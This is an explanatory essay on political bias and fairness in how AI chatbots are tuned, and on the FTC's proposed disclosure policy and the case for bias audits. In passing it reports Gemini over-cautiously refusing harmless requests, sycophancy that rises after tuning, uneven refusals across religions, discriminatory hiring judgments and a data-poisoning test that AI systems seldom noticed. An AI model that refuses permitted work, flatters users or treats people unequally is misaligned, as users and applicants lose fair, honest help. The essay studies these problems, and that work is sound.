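# Political bias, fairness and censorship in the tuning of AI chatbots, and whether the law should require disclosure

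## How a chatbot's answers are tuned, and what bias and censorship mean

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. A model is a poor assistant after its initial training, so developers adjust it. They show it good answers, collect ratings of its answers, write rules for its behaviour, give it standing instructions and add filters. This tuning makes a chatbot useful and keeps it from helping someone build a bomb, for example. It also shapes how the chatbot answers questions about abortion or elections, and users see little of the tuning.

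Tuning has become the subject of a political and legal dispute in the United States. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which covers the models that federal agencies buy. A year later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement under which a company could be deceiving its customers if it steers its model towards ideological aims it has not disclosed. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three groups that campaign on civil liberties and technology, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal.

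The question of whether voter ID laws are fair can show what each kind of tuning does. These US state laws require voters to show identification. Supporters say they prevent fraud, but opponents say they make voting harder, especially for poor and minority voters. *Private Again* (2026), an article on AI agents and discrimination, cites court rulings on both sides. In 2008 the Supreme Court upheld Indiana's law while acknowledging the burden on voters without ID. In 2016 one federal appeals court held that Texas's law had a discriminatory effect on minority voters, and another held that North Carolina had acted with discriminatory intent. An answer that cites only the Indiana ruling and one that cites only the North Carolina ruling can both be accurate in every sentence and still leave opposite impressions.

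### From raw text to rated answers

In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large collection of documents. At this point it can only continue text, so given the question about voter ID, it might follow it with a newspaper column or four more exam questions. Pre-training supplies the facts, arguments and phrases that later stages work with, and the associations between them. If the documents discuss North Carolina's law far more often than Indiana's, the finished chatbot will probably mention North Carolina more readily too.

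Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled four such collections. About one document in twenty leaned left or right, and in all four collections left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones, by a factor of 1.66 to 2.55. The documents were classified by language models, which missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones in a check against human labels, so the true gap may be wider.

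All training after this is called post-training, and it usually begins with example answers. People, or another model, write prompts with good replies, and the model being trained learns to predict those replies. It learns to answer the question and then stop, and it also learns the form of the examples. If the examples on disputed laws all give one paragraph for and one against, its answer on voter ID will tend to do the same.

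The same stage can also introduce unwanted habits. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) tested a model on questions it could answer correctly, adding a hint towards a different answer. The hint changed the model's answer in 5.3% of cases before post-training and in 57.7% after training on example answers. Unlike those questions, whether a voter ID law is fair has no right answer, but a chatbot would probably still sometimes reply differently to "isn't showing ID just common sense?" and "aren't these laws just racist?"

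Next, raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which scores new answers, and then uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train the chatbot to give answers that score well. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the raters' choices. Ratings mostly affect tone, caution and willingness to answer. If raters mark down every blunt verdict on voter ID, the chatbot will learn to hedge, and if they find one side's arguments more reasonable, it will learn to present those arguments better, even if nobody asked for either result.

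The effect of preference training depends on what the raters compare. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked the training of OLMo 3.1, an open model whose makers publish its intermediate versions. The model's preference for harmless options stayed flat during training on example answers and rose sharply when training on preference pairs began. In a sister model, the pairs were ranked on quality of reasoning rather than the assistant's conduct, and the preference never appeared.

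Post-training can also enlarge an unintended imbalance. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They then built training sets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from none to all. On the questions that the training covered, the models favoured the group with more examples even more strongly than the training set did. This happened with all five sequences of training methods tested, though letting the model reason before answering reduced the effect. The models were fairly small and answered multiple-choice questions, so the size of the effect in a commercial chatbot is unknown.

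Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF conclude from how developers build these systems that no stage is purely factual, so there is no unaltered model that a regulator could order a company to restore. That seems right, but an outsider who has a model's intermediate versions, as with OLMo, can still examine its tuning by measuring what a given stage changed, without treating any stage as neutral.

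### Rules, standing instructions and filters

Developers also write down how they want the model to answer. The best-known behaviour rules are OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith. Such rules take effect largely through the training already described. Anthropic uses its constitution at several stages of training, and has Claude use it to produce artificial training data. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes rewarding the model for answers that come closer to a list of written traits, one of which is that nobody should be able to identify the model as conservative or liberal.

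How a chatbot should answer the voter ID question depends largely on how its rules classify it. OpenAI wants factual questions answered from the evidence, and moral ones answered with relevant context but no stance. The fairness of voter ID laws involves both a factual question, whether they keep eligible people from voting, and a moral one, whether the protection they offer is worth a given burden. A model that treats the whole question as moral will present research findings as one side's opinion, and one that treats it all as factual will give a verdict that no evidence can support. On wording, Askell and Carlsmith ask for neutral terms over loaded ones, which here would mean "voter ID law" rather than "voter suppression" or "election integrity".

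A developer's written rules are better evidence of what it wants its model to do than of what the model does. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's rules as partly a target and acknowledges that its models do not yet fully match them, because training lags behind the text, sometimes teaches the wrong thing and cannot cover every case.

Changing the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, is faster because it requires no training. Anthropic publishes the system prompt for its Claude app and reports that it can make a substantial difference to political answers. But other businesses build chatbots on the same models and write their own system prompts. OpenAI gives the example of a developer who instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether the chatbot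 believes in affirmative action, it answers with a flat no and argues against the policy. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know that anyone has overridden the neutral default. A campaign group could likewise instruct the chatbot on its website to argue for one side on voter ID. For ChatGPT itself, OpenAI has pledged never to use system prompts to compromise objectivity on purpose.

By default, OpenAI's models keep the text of these instructions private. The models are not supposed to apply the instructions in a way that misleads the user, unless the developer has explicitly marked them as confidential.

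Last, a content filter, which is a program separate from the model, can check the request or the finished answer and block or replace it. A filter typically determines only whether the answer appears, without changing its facts or tone. A cautious company could use one to block every question that mentions voting and show the user a stock apology.

It is hard to tell from outside which layer produced a refusal. When Brookings, a Washington think tank, gave political quizzes to seven chatbots, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer, while the guardrails on most of the others were easy to get round. Training, a system prompt or a filter could each produce such refusals. Rewording the request sometimes gives a clue. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a Los Angeles voter photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined, but when she asked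 for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic options, it sent her to voter guides. That looks more like an adjustable default than a block on the subject.

### Four complaints under the name of bias

Political skew is a consistent difference in how a model treats comparable requests or claims from different political sides. In Denmark, for example, all of the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when asked whom to vote for, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026).

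Most skew is less obvious than a voting recommendation. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, list seven ways in which an answer can slant without stating an opinion:

- the choice of facts
- framing and emphasis
- loaded wording
- how the answer assigns agency and blame
- which sources it treats as authorities
- moralising or evasion
- double standards of proof

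An answer about voter ID might report what supporters "claim" and what opponents "have documented". Any single answer like this is defensible, and the slant shows only when someone asks the equivalent question with the political sides reversed and compares the two answers.

A chatbot can also be biased in how it treats groups of people, which need not involve politics. OpenAI gives the example of a chatbot that scores a geometry proof five out of five when the student is Mike and 4.5 when the same proof comes from Maria. Disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral produces markedly worse results for a protected group, is harder to judge. The same difficulty arises with voter ID laws. In 2014 a federal appeals court accepted findings that groups differed in how often they held ID, but declined to find a violation of the Voting Rights Act on that ground alone. People who disagree about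 that ruling will probably also disagree about what makes a chatbot unfair.

Chatbots can also refuse requests unevenly. Phan and colleagues show that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a sweeping critique of Christianity on request but declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam, offering narrower criticism of particular laws and movements instead.

Finally, factual distortion means telling users something false, such as that the Supreme Court struck down Indiana's voter ID law. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. An error rate alone doesn't prove political skew, because the errors may not favour one side.

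People use the word "bias" for all of these complaints, but fixing one can make another worse. A chatbot that refuses every question about voter ID treats both parties equally but helps neither. Phan and colleagues therefore score balance of tone separately from helpfulness. They found that Anthropic's published instructions for even-handedness raised the balance score and lowered the helpfulness score by about the same amount. Balance can also reduce accuracy, when a chatbot presents two sides of a question that the evidence has settled. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

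### Censorship by a state and by a company

"Censorship" also has two senses. In the narrower sense, a state suppresses speech, by banning a book or ordering a publisher to drop a subject. In the everyday sense, a private company suppresses speech on its own service, by deleting a post or training a chatbot to avoid a topic. The two can look identical to the user. OpenAI's list of violations includes an answer about Tiananmen Square that describes its monuments and parades but leaves out the 1989 massacre. A government might have demanded that omission, or a company might have chosen it to stay out of trouble.

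The First Amendment restrains the US government and protects private speakers, including their choice of what to leave out. A newspaper is therefore free to turn down a column, and an official who orders it to print the column violates that freedom. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF apply this principle to chatbots. They ask readers to imagine an agency that requires newspapers with undisclosed ideological aims either to change their editorial practices or to carry a prominent disclaimer, which few people would call consumer protection.

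The comparison is strong but imperfect. Newspaper readers know there is an editor, whereas people often take a chatbot for a neutral source, as Phan and colleagues point out. Switching to a rival also does little to help if a handful of companies supply nearly everyone. The three groups accept that industry concentration is a concern and would address it through competition law.

Under this legal distinction, a law against private censorship is itself a government rule about speech. The distinction is harder to apply to jawboning, which is informal government pressure on a company to change what it carries or produces, because the company then appears to be acting by choice.

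### Who decides, and who should know

These complaints have led to three positions. Some people argue that hidden ideological tuning deceives users, who expect accurate answers and get slanted ones. The FTC's proposal follows this reasoning and would let a company avoid a deception charge by prominently disclosing its aims. Others focus on unequal treatment and would require bias audits, which are structured tests of a system with published results, regardless of what the developer intended. Still others see government control of answers as the greater censorship risk. They can still accept some disclosure, and the three groups suggest that a law requiring companies to publish their system prompts might survive in court.

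They disagree about who should decide how a model answers and who should be told. Suppose a chatbot keeps citing North Carolina and never Indiana. Under the FTC's approach, the company could continue this if it told users its aim. Supporters of audits would want someone to test for the pattern and report it even if the company had no such aim. Those who most fear government control would let the developer decide which cases the chatbot cites and let users choose which chatbot to use.

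## The case that hidden ideological tuning deceives users

In February 2024 Google let its Gemini chatbot draw people, then disabled the feature about three weeks later. MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024) reports that Gemini drew racially diverse soldiers when users asked for Nazi-era German ones, and added non-white figures to pictures of the American Founding Fathers. Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024) also mentions Black Vikings and an apparent refusal to draw white people.

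In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, apologised on Google's behalf. The post gave two causes of the errors, both quoted in Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but this "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become "way more cautious" over time and refused harmless requests. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted Gemini to produce false historical pictures or refuse to show any group.

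Google meant to show varied people, and the false pictures were an accident. Those who see hidden tuning as deception object to the added aim itself. The user wanted a picture of a particular army, and Google had given the model a second goal that the user had not requested and could not see. The false pictures were easy to spot, but a written answer tuned in the same way, such as one on voter ID that leaves out the Indiana ruling, would be much harder to catch. The episode shows that a large company can release a product in which a social aim overrides the facts, though it doesn't show how often this happens in text.

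### Neutrality as a condition of federal purchases

Trump's Executive Order 14319 of July 2025 made this complaint the basis of a purchasing rule. Its premise is that ideological biases or social agendas in a model "can distort the quality and accuracy of the output" (George Mason University, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, Executive Order 14319*, 2025). Federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles, which the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* sets out.

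The first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual requests truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, science and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

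That exception makes the order partly a disclosure rule. A user who asks for the case against voter ID laws can still get a one-sided answer. A developer could apparently also give its model a standing political slant, so long as users can easily find out about it. Disclosure is simple if the slant comes from a system prompt, which the developer can publish. A slant introduced unintentionally through raters' choices appears in no document, but the order forbids only intentional slants.

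David Sacks, the White House adviser who designed the order with Sriram Krishnan, told reporters that government contracts would hold models to "a standard of truthfulness", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The Meltzer Center's *AI Meets DEI* quotes the order's account of DEI in AI, which includes the suppression or distortion of facts about race or sex, a complaint about accuracy, but also the incorporation of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model can explain those concepts, and the dispute over them, without telling the user anything false, so on this point the neutrality principle seems to restrict more than truthfulness requires.

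The order allows exceptions for national security systems (Emerging Technology Observatory, *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*, 2025). The White House budget office gave agencies more detailed instructions in memo M-26-04. Neither the order nor the memo protects people who use chatbots at home, so the administration turned to consumer law to protect them.

### The FTC's theory of deception

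In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the FTC to explain how the ban on deceptive practices applies to AI models, including where state laws require changes to a model's truthful answers. The agency had 90 days, according to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026), but took until 1 July 2026, when its commissioners voted 2-0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. In the FTC's announcement (2026), Chairman Andrew Ferguson asked businesses and consumers about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends".

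Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive practices. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) describes the three-part test that the agency has long applied. There must be a representation, omission or practice, it must be likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, and it must be material, meaning that it matters to the consumer's decisions. The FTC has already used Section 5 against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do, such as DoNotPay, which claimed that its chatbot could replace a lawyer. The proposed policy statement would extend the test to the aims that a developer builds into a model.

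The FTC finds the representation in advertising. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) gives two examples: Anthropic has marketed Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", and xAI has called Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC takes such material as a promise, partly explicit and partly implied, that AI systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. Because the promise is about aims, the agency does not treat ordinary hallucinations, the false answers that models give because of technical limits, as deceptive in themselves. A company might still deceive people about how often hallucinations happen. The theory would therefore cover a chatbot whose developer had secretly trained it to leave out the Indiana ruling, but not one that invents a court ruling by mistake.

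The FTC argues that hidden aims would mislead people because they trust chatbots so much on health, money and relationships. It cites a finding that users accept answers without fact-checking more than 90% of the time. The FTC grants that users expect a chatbot to balance accuracy with other goals, such as brevity and clarity, and that someone may even want an inaccurate answer for entertainment, as Zweifel-Keegan points out in *A view from DC*. But it believes users do not expect a hidden agenda.

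*Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) argues that the FTC largely presumes the third element, materiality, and should have to prove it in each case. Sayyed, who directed the agency's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, supports parts of the proposal. He accepts that materiality may well be provable, since people plausibly care whether a system is designed to answer their question or to advance someone's agenda.

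The FTC would ask only whether a company had misled its customers, regardless of whether it tuned its chatbot to shape opinion, quieten public criticism of the chatbot's answers or obey a state law. Sayyed regards it as settled law that the motive makes no difference. Arnold & Porter warn that businesses that adapt someone else's model also face this legal risk, even where they have little control over how it behaves.

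### The "historical injustices" example

The FTC's main illustration is a company that secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions, to correct what the company sees as "historical injustices". If a company did this while advertising accuracy, most people would probably call it deception. However, there is little evidence that any company has done this.

The phrase comes from a Fox News article that the FTC cites, *Anthropic's moral compass architect suggested AI overcorrection could address historical injustices*. The article was about *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023), a paper that Amanda Askell, co-author of Claude's constitution, wrote with other researchers. One experiment tested whether a model treated Black and white students differently. When the researchers asked only the question, the model discriminated against Black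 students by 3%. When they also told it not to consider race and had it reason first, it discriminated in favour of Black students by 7%. The researchers wrote that such over-correction "may be desirable in certain contexts", such as decisions meant to make up for historical injustices, if local law allows it.

That remark is about decisions on people, not answers to factual questions, and the researchers published it openly. It shows that a correction can overshoot and that people at a leading developer could imagine welcoming the result. It doesn't show that Anthropic or anyone else has secretly trained a model to falsify facts. Sayyed notes that the FTC requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for their claims, and thinks the agency should hold its own policy to a similar standard.

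### The cure, and the claim about state law

A company can avoid the charge by telling users about its aims. It would have to disclose clearly that it is "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested", according to the FTC's summary, which appears in Compliance Alliance's *FTC* (2026). A line in the terms of service would not be enough. The further the system's aims are from what people expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026). The FTC gives little guidance beyond this. Arnold & Porter ask, for instance, whether it would be enough to state that a system's answers are designed to comply with the law, including anti-discrimination law.

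The FTC also argues that federal law overrides, or preempts, state laws that would force companies to deceive. Its main target is Colorado's AI law, under which developers can be liable for some discriminatory outcomes. The FTC finds it "predictable" that a company would avoid this liability by suppressing accuracy in favour of "so-called 'equity'" without disclosing it.

Sayyed answers that, under the proposal, a company can obey both laws by adjusting its model as Colorado requires and telling its users that it has done so. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* describes the same option. The FTC could reply that a state law can be preempted merely for obstructing a federal one, and that Colorado's law makes hidden distortion more likely. This argument is weaker than one based on a direct conflict, and no court has ruled on it. If the deception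 lies in failing to disclose the change, it is hard to see why a state may not require the change itself.

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is not currently binding. The comment period closed on 31 July 2026, and the Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August. According to BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), a policy statement is normally the least binding guidance an agency can issue, and it was unusual for the FTC to seek comments on one. Even a final version would only describe how the FTC means to apply existing law. Sayyed argues that a binding duty for the whole industry would require a formal rule, with hearings and court review.

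### A proposal to cover foreign propaganda

Some supporters want the FTC to go further. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that works on national security, calls the proposal an important step but argues that it misses the influence of hostile governments. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) cites its own research finding that American chatbots rely too heavily on state-aligned media when they answer questions about international conflicts. FDD's explanation is that state outlets publish a great deal and don't need to charge readers. It also cites an experiment in which researchers planted false data in a dataset. AI systems that used the dataset reached false conclusions in about half of 450 trials and noticed the manipulation in only 6%.

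FDD wants chatbots to tell users when an answer relies heavily on material from an adversarial government. It also wants the FTC to treat records of where a developer's data came from as support for the developer's accuracy claims. It draws a comparison with paid endorsements, where the FTC already requires people to disclose hidden connections.

Extending the theory to answers shaped by state media would change it considerably. The FTC's complaint is about companies that choose a hidden aim, but no company has chosen one when a chatbot repeats Russian state media because the articles are free. That case looks more like the technical failures that the FTC excludes. Developers also often can't tell which of many millions of documents shaped an answer, whereas a paid reviewer knows who paid. Labels would be easier where a chatbot searches the web and cites its sources, because the source is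 then known.

### Whether users expect neutrality

The theory depends on what reasonable users believe, and the FTC's evidence for this is mostly slogans, such as "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket." Sayyed classes much of this as puffery, the legal term for boasts that ordinary buyers don't take seriously and that the FTC therefore leaves alone. When an advertisement implies a claim that isn't clear on its face, the agency's own policy calls for outside evidence, such as a survey, that people understood it that way. The proposal includes no such evidence. It also treats the whole industry as having made one promise, although the companies have advertised themselves in different words.

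The 90% figure doesn't supply the missing evidence. The FTC took it from a Forbes column about Anthropic research, probably Anthropic's (2026) study of 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. That study counted only checking visible in the chat, so someone who looked up an answer elsewhere, or compared it with what they already knew, would count as not having checked. The users were also probably early adopters. Sayyed points out that even if people do rely on chatbots this heavily, they may still expect chatbots to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone.

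Publishers made far bolder promises of fairness before AI. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, quote the 1922 *Encyclopedia Americana*, which offered readers fairness without "prejudice or bias of any kind". They also recall that in 2004 the FTC's chairman, Timothy Muris, declined to investigate the Fox News slogan "Fair and Balanced", because the agency could not have judged it without judging the news itself. These precedents are better evidence of the FTC's traditional reluctance to police content than of what chatbot users believe, and that reluctance has weakened. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the agency warned Apple News in February 2026 that its choice of stories could deceive users.

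The International Center for Law & Economics examined what the major AI providers tell their users and concluded that the FTC may lack a viable basis for a case. Fentonmiller (2026) complains in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* that the proposal does not identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer.

Some companies have made claims more specific than a slogan, though. *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating* (Roytburg, 2025) describes a developer advertising its neutrality with a number, and OpenAI has pledged not to use ChatGPT's system prompts to compromise objectivity. If a company made a promise like this and then secretly trained its model to favour one party, the FTC could bring an ordinary deception case. Sayyed would limit the policy to claims that someone can check, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or used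 the sources it named. That would make the deception theory much stronger, but it would also put the companies that promise most at greater legal risk, which gives developers a reason to promise less.

Sayyed also suggests that competition may solve part of the problem, since chatbots are cheap, people use them often and anyone can compare them. Competition is better at correcting wrong recipes than political slant, which is hard to see in a single answer. Sayyed accepts that some answers are harder to evaluate than others.

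### Where safety training ends

Every developer steers its model away from some things that users ask for. The FTC accepts this in a footnote, which exempts cybersecurity limits and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect. In another footnote, it admits that the line for bias "may be difficult to draw", but says that a system crosses it by placing one ideological objective above everything else. Few real cases will be that extreme. For example, a chatbot that gives somewhat more space to one side's arguments on voter ID is still mostly designed to answer the question.

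Sayyed objects that the exemptions don't follow from the theory. An undisclosed safety refusal steers a user away from their goal just as much as an answer shaped by an undisclosed concern for equity. The FTC's examples of wrongdoing all involve left-wing aims, and Sayyed thinks the agency should either apply the theory to every hidden aim or produce evidence that users expect some of them and not others.

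The Gemini case shows how hard it would be to separate ideological steering from safety training. Google gave two causes for what happened. The wish to show a range of people is close to what the FTC means by steering, while the excessive caution sounds like safety training that went wrong. But the caution also made Gemini refuse harmless requests, and the two causes would have looked the same to a user who wanted a picture of a white family. Similarly, when a chatbot criticises one religion freely and another only with reservations, its developer may call this a precaution against hatred and a critic may call it ideology.

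Accuracy is a poor guide here as well because, as Zweifel-Keegan observes, it could mean faithfulness to the training data, even when the data are skewed, or faithfulness to the world. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) likewise argues that the FTC misunderstands how developers build models. In the experiment with the students, the model discriminated before anyone told it to ignore race. A developer that left this alone would have no hidden aim to disclose, but one that quietly corrected it might have to explain the change, even though a user who wanted a fair decision would surely have preferred the correction.

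The most workable way to draw the line is probably by what users expect, in keeping with the FTC's own test. Most people presumably know that a chatbot won't help them build a bomb, but far fewer would guess that it had instructions to favour one side on voter ID. The cases in between need evidence. Sayyed points out that the FTC can order companies to hand over information, and could use that power to find out what they promise, what their customers expect and whether the steering the FTC fears is happening.

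## The case for requiring fairness audits

Civil-rights groups worry most that developers will leave models uncorrected and so pass on any discrimination reflected in the records the models learned from. In July 2026 several groups asked the FTC to withdraw its proposal on these grounds. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026), which represents low-income clients, argues that testing a system for bias and correcting it makes the system more accurate. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026), writing with eight other organisations, argues that the documented cases of biased AI arose where legal protections were missing, and that no protection caused them.

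These groups also want to protect different people. The FTC's deception theory protects the person who types a question into a chatbot. The Lawyers' Committee points out that companies also use AI to screen tenants, rank job applicants and decide on loans, and that the people affected may not know about it. A rejected tenant can't rephrase the question or switch to a rival system, and a notice about the developer's aims would not change the decision. These groups therefore want someone to check the results.

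### How discrimination gets into a model

Bias can enter an algorithm without anyone intending it. NCLC lists several points where this can happen. The data may leave some people out, or the people who labelled the data may have been biased. The developer may choose a poor measure of what it wants to predict, or apply patterns from one situation to another where they don't hold. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) gives the example of a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men over women, with no basis in their qualifications, because men hunted for jobs more aggressively.

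Language models pick up stereotypes from ordinary text. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 780 versions of models saved at different points in training. It compared the probabilities each model gave to paired sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". In one small model, the preference for stereotypes formed within roughly the first 7% of pre-training, at about the time the model became fluent. The preference was stronger for stereotypes whose words appeared together more often in the training documents. Changing the mixture of documents made little difference overall. Models trained on five mixtures of two large collections preferred the stereotype in 61% to 63.5% of pairs on one benchmark, where 50% would mean no preference.

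These results support the claim that an uncorrected model repeats what is in its data. But post-training changed the scores only slightly, and Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective correction has to happen during pre-training. An employer that rents a finished model can't do that, but it can test how the model treats its own applicants.

Preferring one sentence to another is also different from making a decision about a person. Brookings describes an earlier test in which researchers at Stanford Law School asked models for advice and changed only the name of the person involved. In most scenarios, the advice disadvantaged people with names that sounded Black. For instance, the models suggested offering more for a used bicycle if the seller's name sounded white.

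Experiments on hiring have had more mixed results. For a 2025 article in *PNAS Nexus*, Jiafu An and colleagues had several language models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names that suggested a race and gender. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but gave Black men lower ones. The differences would shift the chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points.

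*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, a 2025 paper by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, found a larger effect in hiring decisions. The researchers asked models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to decide which candidates should get an interview. With a simple prompt, an instruction not to discriminate removed the bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12%. Wherever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, as critics of "woke AI" would predict.

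Those models are now more than a year old, and neither experiment shows which stage of training produced the bias. But the results are a reason not to assume which way a model leans. There is little in the civil-rights comments about bias in favour of minorities and women, although US employment law protects white and male applicants too. If anything, the finding strengthens the case for audits, since a test that compares the groups would detect bias in either direction. It also shows that an auditor has to test the system under the conditions in which the employer uses it, because a simpler test would have found no bias.

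### When fairness and accuracy conflict

US law distinguishes intentional discrimination from disparate impact. According to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), a system with a disparate impact is unlawful unless it serves a substantial and important interest and no less discriminatory design exists. Nobody has to prove intent, which matters for AI because there is no written explanation of why a model ranked someone last. The Leadership Conference argues that the standard also gives developers a reason to test their systems before someone sues.

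Regulators have long used a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, to decide when to look more closely at a gap in hiring. They divide the selection rate of the less successful group by that of the more successful one, and treat a result below 0.8 as a warning sign. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and a model selects 50 from group A and 35 from group B. The ratio is 35/50, or 0.70, so the model fails. It would pass if it selected 40 from group B.

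Whether that change makes the model more or less accurate depends on how many people in group B are qualified. The table assumes that exactly 50 people in group A are qualified, that the model selects all of them, and that it selects qualified people from group B before unqualified ones.

| Qualified in group B | Selected from group B | Ratio | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 35 | 0.70 | 0 |
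| 35 | 40 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 45 | 35 | 0.70 | 10 |
| 45 | 45 | 0.90 | 0 |

If 35 are qualified, the model made no errors, and raising the number to 40 means selecting five people who can't do the job. If 45 are qualified, the model missed ten of them, perhaps because it learned from the decisions of managers who used to turn such people away. Selecting those ten removes every error and raises the ratio to 0.90. The legal scholars Bambauer and Zarsky likewise distinguish biased error from disparate impact that occurs without it.

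However, the correction has to add qualified applicants. Suppose a company learns that its model rejected ten qualified applicants, and it responds by adding five people picked at random from the 65 that the model rejected in group B. On average, fewer than one of the five will be qualified, and the number of wrong decisions will rise from 10 to about 13, even though the ratio will be 0.80.

A company also can't tell from its own records whether 35 or 45 people are qualified. In both cases the model selects 35, which matches the old labels exactly, so it appears to make no mistakes. Selecting the other ten would count as ten mistakes, even if they are qualified. Finding out requires evidence that doesn't come from the old decisions, such as a fresh review of rejected applications by people who can't see the names.

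So the conflict that the FTC describes, between accuracy and the duty to avoid disparate impact, is real when the labels are right and a company raises the number anyway. *The Volokh Conspiracy*, a law blog, published an early version of this complaint, objecting to experts who recommend altering a model's predictions until the results are proportional and calling this a "crude intervention to confer artificial advantages by race and gender". That is a fair description of moving from 35 to 40 when only 35 are qualified. An employer that bought the tool without being told about the adjustment would also have reason to feel misled, though the seller could solve that by disclosing it.

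But disparate-impact law doesn't require this adjustment. An employer whose model selects exactly the people who can do the job could argue that the model serves an important interest and that no fairer design would work as well. The FTC predicts that companies would quietly adjust the numbers anyway to avoid defending them in court. That is more plausible, but as the Lawyers' Committee notes, the agency cites no case of it.

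Real models also make many mistakes, which leaves more room for equally accurate alternatives than the example suggests. Black et al. (2024) draw on the finding that developers can build many models that perform equally well on the same task but make different errors. They argue that when a system has a disparate impact, there is almost always a less discriminatory one that is just as accurate. Developers are unlikely to find it without looking, so Black et al. want the law to require a search. If they are right, developers can often make a system fairer without making it less accurate, but a company with no duty to search may never learn that it had an alternative.

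The Lawyers' Committee goes further and doubts that such systems can reliably predict human behaviour at all. It points out that under the FTC's theory a company might deceive its customers by fixing a tenant-screening system that approves white applicants and rejects similar Black ones. If the applicants are similar, the system is making mistakes, and fixing it would make it more accurate. The FTC could answer that this fix isn't a distortion, but it has already admitted that it is hard to say what counts as one.

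### Decisions about people and answers to questions

The ACLU opposes the FTC's proposal because it regards a developer's rules about what a chatbot may say as editorial choices that the First Amendment protects and the FTC shouldn't police. Most supporters of audits don't stress this argument. The ACLU distinguishes these rules from the use of AI to decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, which it regards as conduct in which the government has regulated discrimination for decades.

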